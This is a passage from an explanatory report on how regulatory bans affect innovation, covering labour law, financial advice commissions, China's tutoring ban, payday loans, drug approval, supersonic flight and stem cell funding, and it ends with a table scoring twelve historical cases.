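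The law redirected innovation but missed its aim, because the machines that let farmers manage without Mexican workers also let them avoid hiring more Americans at higher wages. Farmers also had to grow less of most crops while inventors worked on machines for them, just as the firm with no good substitute had to shrink in the two-product example.

### Rules that begin at 50 employees

French employers with 50 or more workers have to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of the payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, asked whether these duties discourage firms from inventing. (Aghion also led the study of car patents and fuel prices.)

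A firm that invents something useful usually grows, and a firm just under the threshold would have to take on the new duties if it grew. This can deter small inventions while leaving large ones worthwhile. Suppose the duties cost 30 a year. A firm with 48 workers would lose 20 a year on a small improvement that earned 10 and required 4 more workers. It would still gain 70 a year from an invention that earned 100 and required 40 more workers.

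French data fit this account. The share of firms that innovate rises with size but drops sharply just below 50 workers. That drop could also reflect some other difference between firms of that size, so Aghion and colleagues looked at how firms responded when demand grew in the foreign markets to which they already exported. This is a stronger test, because the firms did not control that demand. Firms usually patented more, but those just below the 50-worker threshold responded much less.

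The researchers used a model to estimate that, across the whole economy, the duties act like a tax of about 2.6 per cent on profits and reduce innovation by about 5.7 per cent, which would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. Consumers would lose the equivalent of at least 2.2 per cent of their spending. These figures depend on the model much more than the dip does. Because the model treats the duties as a tax, the estimates leave out whatever workers gain from a council or a safety committee.

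Only incremental patents fell, meaning those that later inventors cite little or that differ little from earlier ones. Radical patents did not fall, which suggests that the lost inventions were worth less than the fall in patent numbers alone would indicate. A larger share of the remaining patents concerned automation. The result was fewer minor inventions and some redirection towards saving labour.

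Findings differ on which inventions labour law discourages. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2014 comparison by Griffith and Macartney of multinational firms' subsidiaries in different countries, which found that strict job protection reduced radical inventions but not incremental ones. This may be because the studies looked at different kinds of law. A size threshold penalises growth, while protection against dismissal makes it risky to start a project that may later need different staff.

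### Laws that make dismissal costly

American employers can generally dismiss workers without giving a reason. Over several decades, courts in some states made exceptions, including one for dismissals in bad faith. Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi (2022) found in *Shielding firm value* that firms in those states then developed more new cost-cutting production processes, especially in industries where wages were a large share of costs. After a state adopted the good-faith exception, process innovation rose 6.1 to 13.4 per cent more than in states without it, according to UBC Sauder, the business school where two of the researchers work. Adoption in a neighbouring state had no effect on firms' process innovation, which makes a regional economic trend a less likely explanation.

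Workers are more expensive to employ when firms cannot easily dismiss them, so the mechanism resembles the one on Californian farms. Firms that were good at innovating bought more equipment and employed fewer people.

*Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, 2024) examines the opposite change, in European countries that substantially loosened protection for temporary workers between 2000 and 2016. Among innovative firms, the share introducing new products rose by 15 per cent of its earlier level, while the share specialising in new processes fell by 35 per cent. Once workers were easier to let go, firms moved away from processes meant to cut labour costs. The effect on the direction of innovation is fairly credible because two different methods, one using American court decisions and the other European surveys, give consistent results.

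The effect on the amount of innovation is less clear. *Penalizing Underdogs* also used the American court decisions and found that firms lagging behind their competitors produced fewer and less influential patents after job protection increased. The fall was mainly in radical inventions, which can require a firm to reorganise its staff. An average across all firms would hide the difference between them, since the same law can lead strong firms to automate and lagging firms to give up ambitious projects.

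### Who gained and who lost

Match workers gained most clearly. Among the American workers investigated, 95 per cent of the women and 83 per cent of the children under 16 had jobs that exposed them to phosphorus. Diamond gave up the income it could have earned by charging competitors for its patent. Fireworks workers, whom the law left out, continued to get the disease, often without compensation. One young woman who lost much of her jaw settled her claim for $16,500, but a state commission rejected another woman's claim because the state's compensation law did not cover diseases caused by work.

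The Office of Technology Assessment reports that lung disease among textile workers fell from 20 per cent of the workforce to about 1 per cent as dust levels came down, though the new machines needed fewer workers. Some PVC makers earned money by licensing their new processes. In lead recycling, low prices and new rules together forced many small smelters to close. The remaining workers had much less lead in their blood, but the air was still over the limit and they had to wear respirators.

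Mexican farm workers lost legal access to seasonal jobs in the United States, and American workers did not get higher wages as a result. Landowners lost too, since the relative fall in farm values that San found had not reversed by 1982. The makers of harvesting machines presumably gained, and shoppers may have gained if the machines eventually made food cheaper, but San did not measure either gain.

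In France, workers in a firm that stays at 49 employees go without the council and safety committee that workers in firms above the threshold have. Consumers bear part of the cost through slower growth. American workers who kept their jobs after the court decisions had more security, but the most innovative firms employed fewer people. In a 2019 version of their study, Bena and colleagues reported that these firms also avoided the fall in value that costlier dismissal would have caused, so shareholders in the firms best able to automate were largely protected from the cost of the law.

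## What happened when governments banned a way of earning money?

The rules discussed so far restricted a substance, an emission or the terms on which firms employ people. A government can also leave a service legal but ban the way firms earn money from it, as proposals to ban advertising based on personal data would do. A firm that loses its income this way may survive by moving into another business, which is good for its owners, but its customers gain only if somebody finds another way to fund the service. Firms and customers fared very differently when Britain banned commissions for financial advisers, China banned for-profit tutoring, and some American states restricted payday loans.

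### Commissions for financial advisers in Britain

Before 2013, a British saver who saw a financial adviser usually paid nothing at the time. The company whose pension or fund the adviser recommended paid the adviser a commission, then recovered it from the saver through the product's yearly charges. The *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), a joint report by the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, said that many savers wrongly believed the advice was free and that advisers had a reason to favour whichever product paid them most. On a £20,000 investment, an adviser choosing between two equally suitable funds would earn £400 more by recommending one that paid a 3 per cent commission than one that paid 1 per cent.

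The Retail Distribution Review, a package of rules that mostly took effect at the end of 2012, banned these commissions on advised investments, so advisers had to charge their clients instead. It also raised the minimum qualification for advisers and made them declare whether they chose from the whole market or a limited range. In April 2014 the regulator applied similar rules to investment platforms, the websites where people buy funds, which had been taking a share of the funds' fees.

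The consultancy Europe Economics studied the first two years of the ban on commission for the FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014). It found that, around the date of the ban, sales of products that had paid high commissions fell abruptly and sales of those that had paid little or none rose abruptly. Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commission, but advisers' own charges rose for at least some clients, and the consultants could not tell whether investing had become cheaper overall.

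Later figures don't settle that. The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found that advisers charged on average 2.4 per cent of the sum invested at the start and 0.8 per cent a year after that, while the investments cost another 1.1 per cent a year. Someone with £100,000 would pay £2,400 at the start and then about £1,900 a year. Firms hardly competed on price. More than 80 per cent of ongoing advice services charged one of three round rates, and those charging 1 per cent were not noticeably different from those charging 0.5 per cent.

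Where advice firms offered a choice, they also placed more than 90 per cent of new customers in ongoing services, and the FCA was concerned that some were paying for a service they did not need. Advisers no longer had a reason to recommend the wrong product, but they still had a reason to sell too much advice. That looks like a mild case of regrettable substitution, though clients' satisfaction with advice rose between 2017 and 2020 and new complaints to the ombudsman fell.

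Investment platforms allow a cleaner test, because they offer no personal service that might justify a higher price. *Best buys and own brands* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data on three large platforms from 2006 to 2015. Before the ban, platforms were more likely to recommend funds that gave them a larger share of their fees. Investors could not see these payments and followed the recommendations. After the ban, costs to investors fell by 0.26 percentage points on funds that were available throughout, and by 0.33 points when the researchers included funds that platforms had dropped or added, a saving of £26 to £33 a year on £10,000. The recommendations also became a better guide to which funds would do well.

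But the platforms then favoured their own funds even more in their recommendations, a conflict of interest the ban did not cover. Investors can at least see the platform's name on such a fund, and Cookson and colleagues found that investors gave these recommendations less weight.

### Who stopped getting advice

Britain lost about 9,000 of its 40,000 advisers between the end of 2011 and early 2013, according to Miller's *Ten things the Cass Business School found out about your sector*, so most of the fall came before the ban took effect. Most of those who left had worked for banks and building societies. The ban was only one reason, since branch sales were becoming less profitable and banks were paying compensation for earlier mis-selling. The FCA, using different data, counted about 36,400 advisers at the end of 2019, slightly more than its own estimate for 2012.

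Banks had been more likely than small advice firms to serve people with modest savings, and the remaining firms had little reason to take on those customers. Firms told the FCA that taking on a new client costs them around £1,000, almost regardless of the client's wealth. At the average initial charge of 2.4 per cent, a client with £25,000 brings in £600, and the firm covers its cost only if the client has at least about £42,000. Most people without an adviser said they would expect to pay no more than £250, though under the old system they might have paid far more without noticing.

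A survey cited by the FCA found that the proportion of firms asking for a portfolio of at least £100,000 rose from about 13 per cent in 2013 to 32 per cent in 2015. In 2014 Europe Economics had found little evidence that advice had become harder to get, and argued that people who decline it at its true price are making a choice. That may be right for someone with £5,000 to invest, who would lose much of the gain in fees, but it is less convincing for someone with £40,000 in a savings account. By 2020 an estimated 8.4 million people with at least £10,000 to invest had received no formal support with their investments in the past year, though nobody knows how many of them would have received it without the ban.

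The advice firms survived by keeping the clients who could pay, and their average revenue from retail investments rose by about 54 per cent between 2013 and 2019. The investments on which they charged a percentage also rose in value over that period.

### Did automated advice fill the gap?

Automated advice, in which a customer answers questions online and an algorithm recommends investments, was the best candidate for an innovation that served the people left out. It cost about 0.8 per cent a year, including investment charges, compared with 1.9 per cent for a human adviser. Assets under automated advice grew from £0.4 billion in 2016 to £3.2 billion in 2019, according to the FCA.

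That was still less than 0.5 per cent of the retail investment market. The proportion of adults using such a service barely changed, from 1.4 per cent in 2017 to 1.3 per cent in 2020. Most users were confident people with more than £10,000 who could have gone to a human adviser. Less confident savers wanted to speak to somebody and distrusted brands they didn't know.

Firms had also considered a cheaper human service, limited to one simple need, for the market the ban had left unserved, but many decided it would not be profitable. At the same percentage fee, ten clients with £25,000 each produce the same revenue as one with £250,000, but the firm has to take on ten people instead of one. Other rules made a limited service risky. Firms feared that the regulator or the ombudsman would judge it by the standards of full advice, and some were unsure where general guidance ended and regulated advice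 began.

The FCA has since changed those rules. It estimates that advice and guidance firms underserve about 23 million people. Since 6 April 2026, more than 13 years after the ban, authorised firms have been able to offer "targeted support", meaning suggestions designed for groups of people with similar circumstances. Panayi (2026) reported in *'Slow start' expected for targeted support as rules go live* that only 19 firms were using the FCA's support service for applicants in January.

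The regulator's evidence mostly compares the whole country before and after the ban, with no unaffected group. Higher qualification requirements took effect at the same time, and in 2015 the government gave people much more freedom over their pension savings, which probably raised demand for advice. The effect on product charges is the most credible finding, partly because a better-designed study of Israel found a similar effect. In 2013 Israel reduced commissions by different amounts for different types of fund. Sokolinski's *Regulating Commission-Based Financial Advice* used these differences to estimate the effect, and found that fund fees fell a great deal and investors put in more money. But Israel cut commissions rather than abolishing them, so the result is weak evidence on whether small savers lose access to advice when commissions end altogether.

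The British ban mainly led advisers to adopt an existing model. Some had already charged fees before 2013, and the rest copied them. The ban also redirected some innovation towards automated advice, but too little to replace what small savers had lost. Ring (2016) reached a similar judgement in *The retail distribution review*, crediting the reform with less commission bias and more professional advisers but finding that it left needs unmet.

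### For-profit tutoring in China

In July 2021 the Chinese government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. Existing firms had to become non-profits or close, and the government also restricted their teaching hours and the homework that schools could set. Bloomberg's *China's $100 Billion Tutoring Ban Backfires, Spawning Black Market* (2023) reports that the government aimed to ease the burden on families and curb the "disorderly expansion of capital" in the industry. Firms could still earn money from other lessons, such as music or sport, and the education ministry clarified within days which subjects the ban covered, according to Cornell Policy Review's *The Chinese Double Reduction Policy*.

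China's tutoring industry collapsed after the government banned its business model. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, studied online job advertisements and company registrations. Within four months, job advertisements by tutoring-related firms had fallen by 89 per cent, the number of new firms had halved and closures had tripled. To isolate the ban's effect, the researchers compared cities with many school-age children, which had more tutoring to lose, with cities that had fewer. A city with 10,000 more children lost about 50 more education job openings a month. Scaled up to the whole country, the estimated loss was more than 3 million openings in four months.

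Arts and sports schools also shrank, although the government was encouraging them. Huang and colleagues think this was partly because the same entrepreneurs often owned both kinds of business, and losing one damaged the other. A government may therefore be wrong to expect firms to move from a banned business into a related, permitted one, because the ban can take away the money they need to make the move.

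The collapse was so sudden that the ban almost certainly caused it. The figure of 3 million is less certain, because it is extrapolated from differences between cities and counts advertised openings, not jobs. It may overstate how much teaching work disappeared, since a teacher who began giving private lessons at home would not have advertised a job.

New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, moved into online retail, with former teachers selling farm produce and books in live video broadcasts. Shareholders and some of the staff benefited, but pupils who had lost their English lessons gained nothing from the new business. New Oriental would be a success in a count of surviving firms and would even look innovative in a count of new businesses.

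Other education companies moved into learning tablets and software for home use, which do serve the original customers. The consumer market for educational devices grew from 25.2 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in 2020 to 51.2 billion yuan in 2023, according to Caixin Global's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets, AI Fuels China's New Edtech Boom* (2026). Some of this growth would have happened anyway, since the pandemic had accustomed families to learning at home. Even if the ban caused all of it, the redirection was small, because the extra 26 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion) is only about 4 per cent of the $100 billion the tutoring industry had been worth.

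### Where the families went

Caixin Global also reports that families' total spending on education did not fall. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) surveyed households for *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*. They measured how strictly each city enforced the policy by counting the official documents and news articles that mentioned enforcement, then compared how families' behaviour changed over time in different cities. Where enforcement was stricter, children became more likely to have private tutoring, and families spent more on it. Most of the increase was in individual lessons, which officials find harder to police than openly run tutoring schools.

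One weakness of this method is that officials may publish more about enforcement in cities where illegal tutoring is already growing, which would make enforcement appear to cause that growth. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Searches for individual tutoring on Baidu, China's main search engine, jumped after the announcement while interest in tutoring companies slipped, and Bloomberg described a black market in tutoring two years later.

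Individual lessons also cost more. If a tutor wants to earn 300 yuan an hour, each child in a class of 15 pays 20 yuan, while a child taught alone pays 300. Liu and colleagues found that the poorest quarter of families did not increase their spending on tutoring and that their children's results got worse. Parents in these families spent much more time helping with schoolwork, and more of the mothers took jobs. Better-off families bought more tutoring, and the richer they were, the more they bought. On this evidence, the ban increased both spending and inequality, which the government had wanted to reduce.

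The ban therefore destroyed the legal industry, but its main outcome was evasion. The company records show which firms closed but not where their owners and teachers went next, so it is unclear how many of the people giving private lessons had worked for the banned firms. Demand was strong, private lessons needed only a teacher and a kitchen table, and the chance of being caught was presumably low. The firm with two products would defy a ban under roughly these conditions.

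### Payday loans in the United States

A payday loan is usually for a few hundred dollars, and the borrower repays it on the next payday. A typical charge is $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks, which is about 390 per cent a year. Some American states forbid these loans, and others cap the price. A cap can have the same effect as a ban. Under a cap of 36 per cent a year, a lender earns about $4 on a two-week loan of $300, instead of $45, and that $4 has to cover staff, rent and unpaid loans.

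When Ohio capped the annual cost of short-term loans at 28 per cent in 2008, some lenders kept making expensive ones by obtaining licences under a law meant for mortgages. The state's supreme court allowed this in 2014, and legislators did not close the loophole until 2018.

Researchers have also studied what borrowers did where the restrictions worked. In a 2010 study, Jonathan Zinman surveyed payday borrowers in Oregon and neighbouring Washington before and after Oregon capped the price of the loans in 2007. Borrowing fell in Oregon relative to Washington, but former customers partly replaced the loans with bank overdrafts and late payment of bills, and their finances seemed to get worse. In a 2012 study, Donald Morgan, Michael Strain and Ihab Seblani compared many states and found that bounced cheques and banks' income from overdraft fees rose after bans. Neil Bhutta, Jacob Goldin and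 Tatiana Homonoff reported in 2016 that bans reduced payday lending, but that borrowers turned to other expensive credit, such as pawnshop loans, rather than credit cards.

These substitutes can be worse than the loan. Someone who is $100 short might pay $15 for a payday loan, while a bank might charge more than twice that for a single bounced cheque. This is regrettable substitution without invention, since pawnshops and overdrafts already existed.

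Brian Melzer, however, found in 2011 that access to payday loans harmed households. In states that did not allow the loans, households near the border of a state that did had more trouble paying their mortgage, rent and utility bills than those living farther away. This comparison is less open to the objection that states restrict payday loans when borrowers are already in difficulty, although people near a border may differ in other ways.

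Both results may be right. Zinman surveyed people who already relied on the loans and had just lost them, over a few months. Melzer's households had lived with or without nearby lenders for longer, and some of those without had presumably never started borrowing. A ban could therefore hurt existing customers at first and later protect people who would have become customers. Adair Morse's 2011 study of natural disasters in California offers another explanation. Neighbourhoods with payday lenders had fewer foreclosures after a disaster than similar ones without them, so the loans may help in a one-off emergency even if they harm people who borrow repeatedly.

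All these studies measured borrowing and hardship, and none looked for new kinds of loans. They are good evidence that borrowers turned to products that were already available, but they cannot rule out that a lender somewhere responded to a cap by finding a cheaper way to lend $300.

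## When does a ban hold innovation back or send it abroad?

Americans who lost access to payday loans mostly turned to existing forms of credit. After some other rules, research shrank or moved to another country. Three notable American cases are a 1962 law on new drugs, a 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land, and a 2001 limit on public money for stem cell research.

### Proof that a drug works

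Under a 1938 law, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. It could start selling the drug if the agency raised no objection within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress also required evidence that a drug worked, ended automatic approval, and made companies send the FDA their plans before testing a drug on people.

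New drugs then became much rarer. Companies introduced 233 new compounds in the United States between 1957 and 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman modelled how demand for medicines had led to new drugs between 1948 and 1962, and used the model to forecast how many would have appeared later without the law. He attributed the entire shortfall from that forecast to the law. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, Peltzman concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs a year and doubled the cost of developing one, at a net cost of $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

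The FDA first replied that most of the missing drugs were no loss. In 1974 its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said that companies were still developing important new drugs at about the same rate as 20 years earlier. If so, the law had mainly kept out marginal or useless products, as Congress intended.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found little support for this reply in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Most academic lists of important drugs also showed a decline, and recently introduced drugs' share of sales fell from 20 per cent to 5.5 per cent. Ratings that Peltzman had collected from hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association suggested that fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law. At 10 per cent, about 23 of the 233 earlier drugs would have been ineffective, yet the number of new drugs fell by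 140. These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the experts presumably had to judge many older drugs without the trials that the law later required. Sales are also imperfect evidence, since doctors can prescribe drugs that don't work.

A proof requirement is also likely to keep out some good drugs. Suppose the required trials add 30 to the cost of every drug. A drug that earns 100 and otherwise costs 40 to develop is still worth developing. One that costs the same but earns 60 is not, however well it works. Patients with rare diseases are likely to lose most, because drugs for them have few buyers. But doctors may prescribe a proven drug more readily, which would raise its earnings.

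A different problem with Peltzman's estimate is that the law was not the only thing that changed. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that new drugs would have become rarer even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Schmidt later argued that companies had already made the easier discoveries.

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where thalidomide had also done harm but companies did not have to prove formally that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. If the American number would otherwise have fallen only as much as the British one, the American law requiring this proof roughly halved it. Using more years of American data, they estimated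 that the law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3.

The comparison with Britain is better evidence than Peltzman's forecast. Its estimate may be too low, because Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 and British companies had to meet American rules to sell in the United States. But the British figures include only two years before 1962, and one country is a weak comparison group. The law probably reduced drug development considerably, though how much is uncertain.

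After 1962, companies also introduced a growing share of American drug discoveries in Britain first, or only there. The shift took years, partly because American law made it hard to export drugs that the FDA was still reviewing. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation also became more concentrated in large multinational companies, which could presumably pay for trials more easily and launch a drug in several countries.

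The law may still have been worthwhile, since patients gained from better information about the drugs that remained. It may also have been possible to require the same proof with less delay. The working paper *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, and the makers of those vaccines still ran large trials.

### A speed limit for aircraft

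An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a boom. In the 1960s, booms from military aircraft broke windows and dishes, according to *FAA Takes First Step to Scrap the Ban on Supersonic Flights* (Novak, 2026). In 1973, after a public backlash against test flights, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special permission. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that entered service in 1976, flew mainly over the Atlantic.

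The FAA limited speed, although its concern was noise. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that in 1973 researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and the technology for monitoring booms was poor. A speed limit was easy to apply, but it treated an aircraft whose boom never reached the ground like one that broke windows. A company could get permission to test a quiet supersonic aircraft in a restricted area, but could not use it to carry passengers across the country at supersonic speed. Engineers who solved the noise problem therefore could not have sold supersonic travel on overland routes.

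The FAA also had trouble writing a better rule. In 1990 it proposed noise limits for supersonic aircraft at take-off and landing, but it withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it needed more research. Regulators had few aircraft to study, and companies had little reason to build any without knowing what the rules would be.

Two ways of reducing the boom now look feasible. One is to fly at a height and speed at which, in the right weather, the atmosphere bends the boom away before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American manufacturer, demonstrated this in February 2025, and NASA has also done so. The other is to change the aircraft's shape. NASA has built an experimental aircraft, the X-59, whose shape softens the boom to a "thump", according to AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026). NASA intends to use the X-59's flights to study how people react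 and to help regulators set a noise limit. A private company would have had little reason to pay for this research while the ban remained.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. A year later the agency proposed replacing it with a performance standard. Operators could fly at any speed if the boom's pressure at ground level stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, and they could propose their own method of showing this. Congress is also considering legislation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

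The proposed limit would still favour one technology. Airlines could use the method that keeps the boom off the ground, but they could not fly an aircraft whose soft boom exceeds the limit. The FAA wants more research before it allows soft booms, and the United Nations aviation agency does not expect to finish its own standard for them until 2031. The FAA still has to set take-off and landing limits, and it does not expect a company to apply for full certification before then.

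Nobody has a good estimate of the innovation lost since 1973. The FAA's estimate of savings from the new rule, about $2.4 million, covers only the paperwork for special permissions. The ban does not fully explain the lack of new supersonic airliners, because airlines could still fly supersonic over the oceans and no manufacturer produced a successor to Concorde for those routes. But losing overland routes shrank the potential market for any new design, which made research less attractive. The case is strong evidence that the rule did not reward quietness, but it offers little evidence of how many quiet aircraft a better rule would have produced.

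### Public money for stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers obtained them by destroying embryos, which many Americans thought wrong. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal funding for research on cell lines (populations of cells kept growing in a laboratory) that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones.

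The policy did not ban the research. Scientists could still use private, state or local money, and the policy opened the first clear route to federal funding. But few of the approved cell lines were useful for developing treatments, mostly because of contamination with mouse cells. Laboratories that studied new lines also had to keep that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for.

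Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 founding papers in the field, sorted by whether the main contact author worked in the United States. For comparison, they did the same with 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 but that the government had not restricted. If the American contribution fell relative to the foreign one in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

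In 2002–03, American output was about 59 per cent lower than this comparison implied, and in 2004–07 it was 29 per cent lower. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. American researchers had largely recovered before President Obama reversed the funding limits in 2009.

The August decision can explain little of the shortfall in 2001, when American output was already 51 per cent below the expected level, because Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They attribute the early drop to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration suspended decisions on stem cell grants. If they are right, scientists began to leave the field or delay their projects before they knew what the rule would be.

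The recovery depended on whether scientists had other funding or foreign collaborators. Output at the 25 leading American universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only in part. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments helped less, since their first grants for research projects came only in December 2005. The number of papers that Americans wrote with scientists abroad fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number with only American authors fell much more. Britain, Israel and Singapore, among others, had looser rules, so Americans could work with laboratories there.

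The estimate compares countries, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost research moved abroad and how much was never done. Suppose American and foreign laboratories each produce 100 papers a year. If 30 papers' worth of work moves abroad, the ratio of American to foreign papers falls from 1 to 70/130, or about 0.54. The ratio would fall just as far if American laboratories produced only 54 papers and foreign laboratories still produced 100, but the world would then have lost 46 papers.

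Some scientists may instead have switched to adult or animal stem cells, which the policy did not restrict. Furman and colleagues thought this likely enough to reject research on those cells as their main comparison group. Their method would also miss a new technique that did not build on the founding papers, so it is poorly suited to detecting redirection.

### What makes innovation more likely?

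Hart's 2018 review of environmental rules lists twelve conditions from the research literature that each make firms more likely to respond to a rule by innovating. One is public support for technology, and the other eleven fall into four groups.

For a ban to prompt innovation, firms must expect compliance by existing methods to be expensive and must see a promising way to make it cheaper. If existing methods are cheap, firms adopt them, as the match makers did. Firms also need spare money to try new methods and a moderate amount of competition. Electric utilities with no rivals have little reason to invent, while furniture makers have so many competitors that their inventions are quickly copied. Car makers in 1970 had the catalytic converter to work on, but they had no comparable candidate when California required zero-emission cars in 1990. CFC producers expected to find chemicals that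 would work in existing air conditioners, and their industry spends 6.7 per cent of its revenue on research, against less than 4 per cent for the average manufacturer.

For a ban to redirect innovation, managers must believe that regulators will catch and punish violations, that courts or legislators will not overturn the rule, and that it will become stricter. Patents on emission controls declined as Congress postponed its limits on car emissions. CFC producers expected their limits to tighten and kept investing. Hart reports that by 2018 American makers of cooling equipment had budgeted $5 billion over ten years for products without hydrofluorocarbons and were asking the government for a "firm timetable".

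However, lasting enforcement helps only if the rule is good. The FAA has enforced the supersonic ban for more than 50 years, which has given companies good reason not to develop quiet supersonic aircraft.

Hart finds less evidence of firms fleeing strict countries than people often expect. Multinational companies often design for the strictest market because they expect other countries to catch up. This makes most sense when a rule covers whatever firms sell in a country, wherever they make it, as the car limits did. Drug companies could launch a product in Britain first, but they still needed the FDA's approval to reach American patients. Stem cell scientists could avoid their limit more easily, because it covered only federal money and they could share the work with colleagues abroad. Chinese tutors could get around their ban without leaving the country.

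**Performance standards set results and leave the method open**, so firms can look for cheaper ways to comply, but regulators need to know the industry well enough to set the right level. Hart's conditions therefore include regulators who understand the technology and exchange information openly with firms. Among rules that don't work this way, the supersonic ban is the clearest failure. A less obvious one is a requirement to use the "best available" technology, which spreads existing equipment but gives firms little reason to improve on it. Hart's example is the American rules on chlorine in paper-making in the 1990s.

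Rules that require a result don't always redirect innovation either. American fuel-economy standards in the 1990s and 2000s were so loose that car makers used better engines to sell heavier and more powerful cars. When power stations received tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, many met the limit by buying cleaner coal from the western states, which required no new technology.

Hart warns that no condition or combination of conditions is a "magic bullet". The conditions can also work against each other. For instance, regulators who learn about an industry by spending time with the people who run it may come to share their views. Hart holds up the FDA as a regulator that built real expertise over decades, yet new drugs became much scarcer after 1962. The list comes from research on environmental rules, so applying it to drugs or financial advice is an extrapolation. It also doesn't give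 the conditions weights, so nobody can add them up into a forecast.

Because of this uncertainty, Hart advises governments to first study the conditions they cannot change, such as the state of the technology, and to set ambitious long-term goals only if those conditions look favourable. Hart also advises them to be ready to loosen the schedule if the technology fails to arrive.

### Paying for research as well

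Firms may choose not to develop an invention that rivals can copy cheaply, which is the spillover problem discussed earlier with the Porter hypothesis. Hart therefore recommends combining regulation with public money for research.

The best example is the scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from power station smoke. While the Environmental Protection Agency was carrying out the 1970 clean air law, it helped pay for three pilot plants that tested competing designs. Utilities had predicted bankruptcies, but the devices turned out to be inexpensive, and Hart gives the pilot plants much of the credit. NASA's work on quiet aircraft has a similar purpose, since its results will be available to every manufacturer and to regulators.

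Public funding can also steer research without a ban, as the stem cell policy did by paying for work on some cell lines and not others. After a few years, only scientists with access to private donors could ignore the funding limits. Public funding is therefore likely to have the most influence in fields where private money is scarce.

The scrubber's low cost is evidence for regulation and public money together, so it would be a mistake to credit the rule alone.

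### Scoring the historical cases

The table applies the four groups to twelve cases. In the last of the four scoring columns, "yes" means the rule set an outcome, "partly" means it restricted one substance, practice or source and left others open, and "no" means even a harmless version was illegal. The scores are judgements made with hindsight, which makes it easy to call an alternative reachable because somebody has since reached it.

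Only the Montreal Protocol scores "yes" throughout, and it produced the clearest burst of invention. The car limits come close. But the match tax scores almost as well and led only to adoption, not invention. The end of the Bracero program scores lower, yet it redirected invention for at least 15 years. With twelve cases, chosen because people had studied them, any link between score and invention is suggestive at best. The scores seem more useful for spotting how a rule might fail. Where people could avoid a rule, they generally did, and where no alternative was within reach, firms fought the rule or customers went without.

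| Case | Reachable alternative | Credible, lasting enforcement | Few places to escape to | Sets results, not methods | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax on white phosphorus matches, 1912 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Adoption of an existing substitute |
| US proof that drugs work, 1962 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Some suppression; more drugs launched abroad first |
| End of the Bracero program, 1964 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Redirection to farm machines; some crops shrank |
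| US car exhaust limits, 1970 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Redirection, several years late |
| US ban on supersonic flight over land, 1973 | No | Yes | Partly | No | Probably some suppression; size unknown |
| Montreal Protocol on CFCs, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Redirection; some regrettable substitution |
| California Zero Emission Vehicle rule, 1990 | No | No | Yes | Partly | Lobbying and retreat; long-run effect disputed |
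| US limits on stem cell funding, 2001 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Temporary fall in US output; more reliance on foreign partners |
| US state limits on payday loans, various years | No | Partly | No | Partly | Regrettable substitution by existing credit |
| British ban on advisers' commissions, 2012 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Adoption of fees; small savers lost out |
| China's ban on for-profit tutoring, 2021 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Evasion through private lessons |
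| Swedish safety rules for phosphorus matches, 1870 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Old method continued; workers still fell ill |

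## Did European privacy law redirect AI research or shrink it?

None of the twelve historical cases concerned AI. The nearest thing to a test is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because much AI learns from personal data and the GDPR makes that data harder to use. If data becomes more costly, the theory of directed technical change predicts that inventors will work more on AI that needs little of it. European firms could also do less AI research, or leave it to large companies that already hold plenty of data. Researchers have found some evidence of all three.

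### What the law requires

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and has applied it since 25 May 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person and binds foreign firms that handle Europeans' data.

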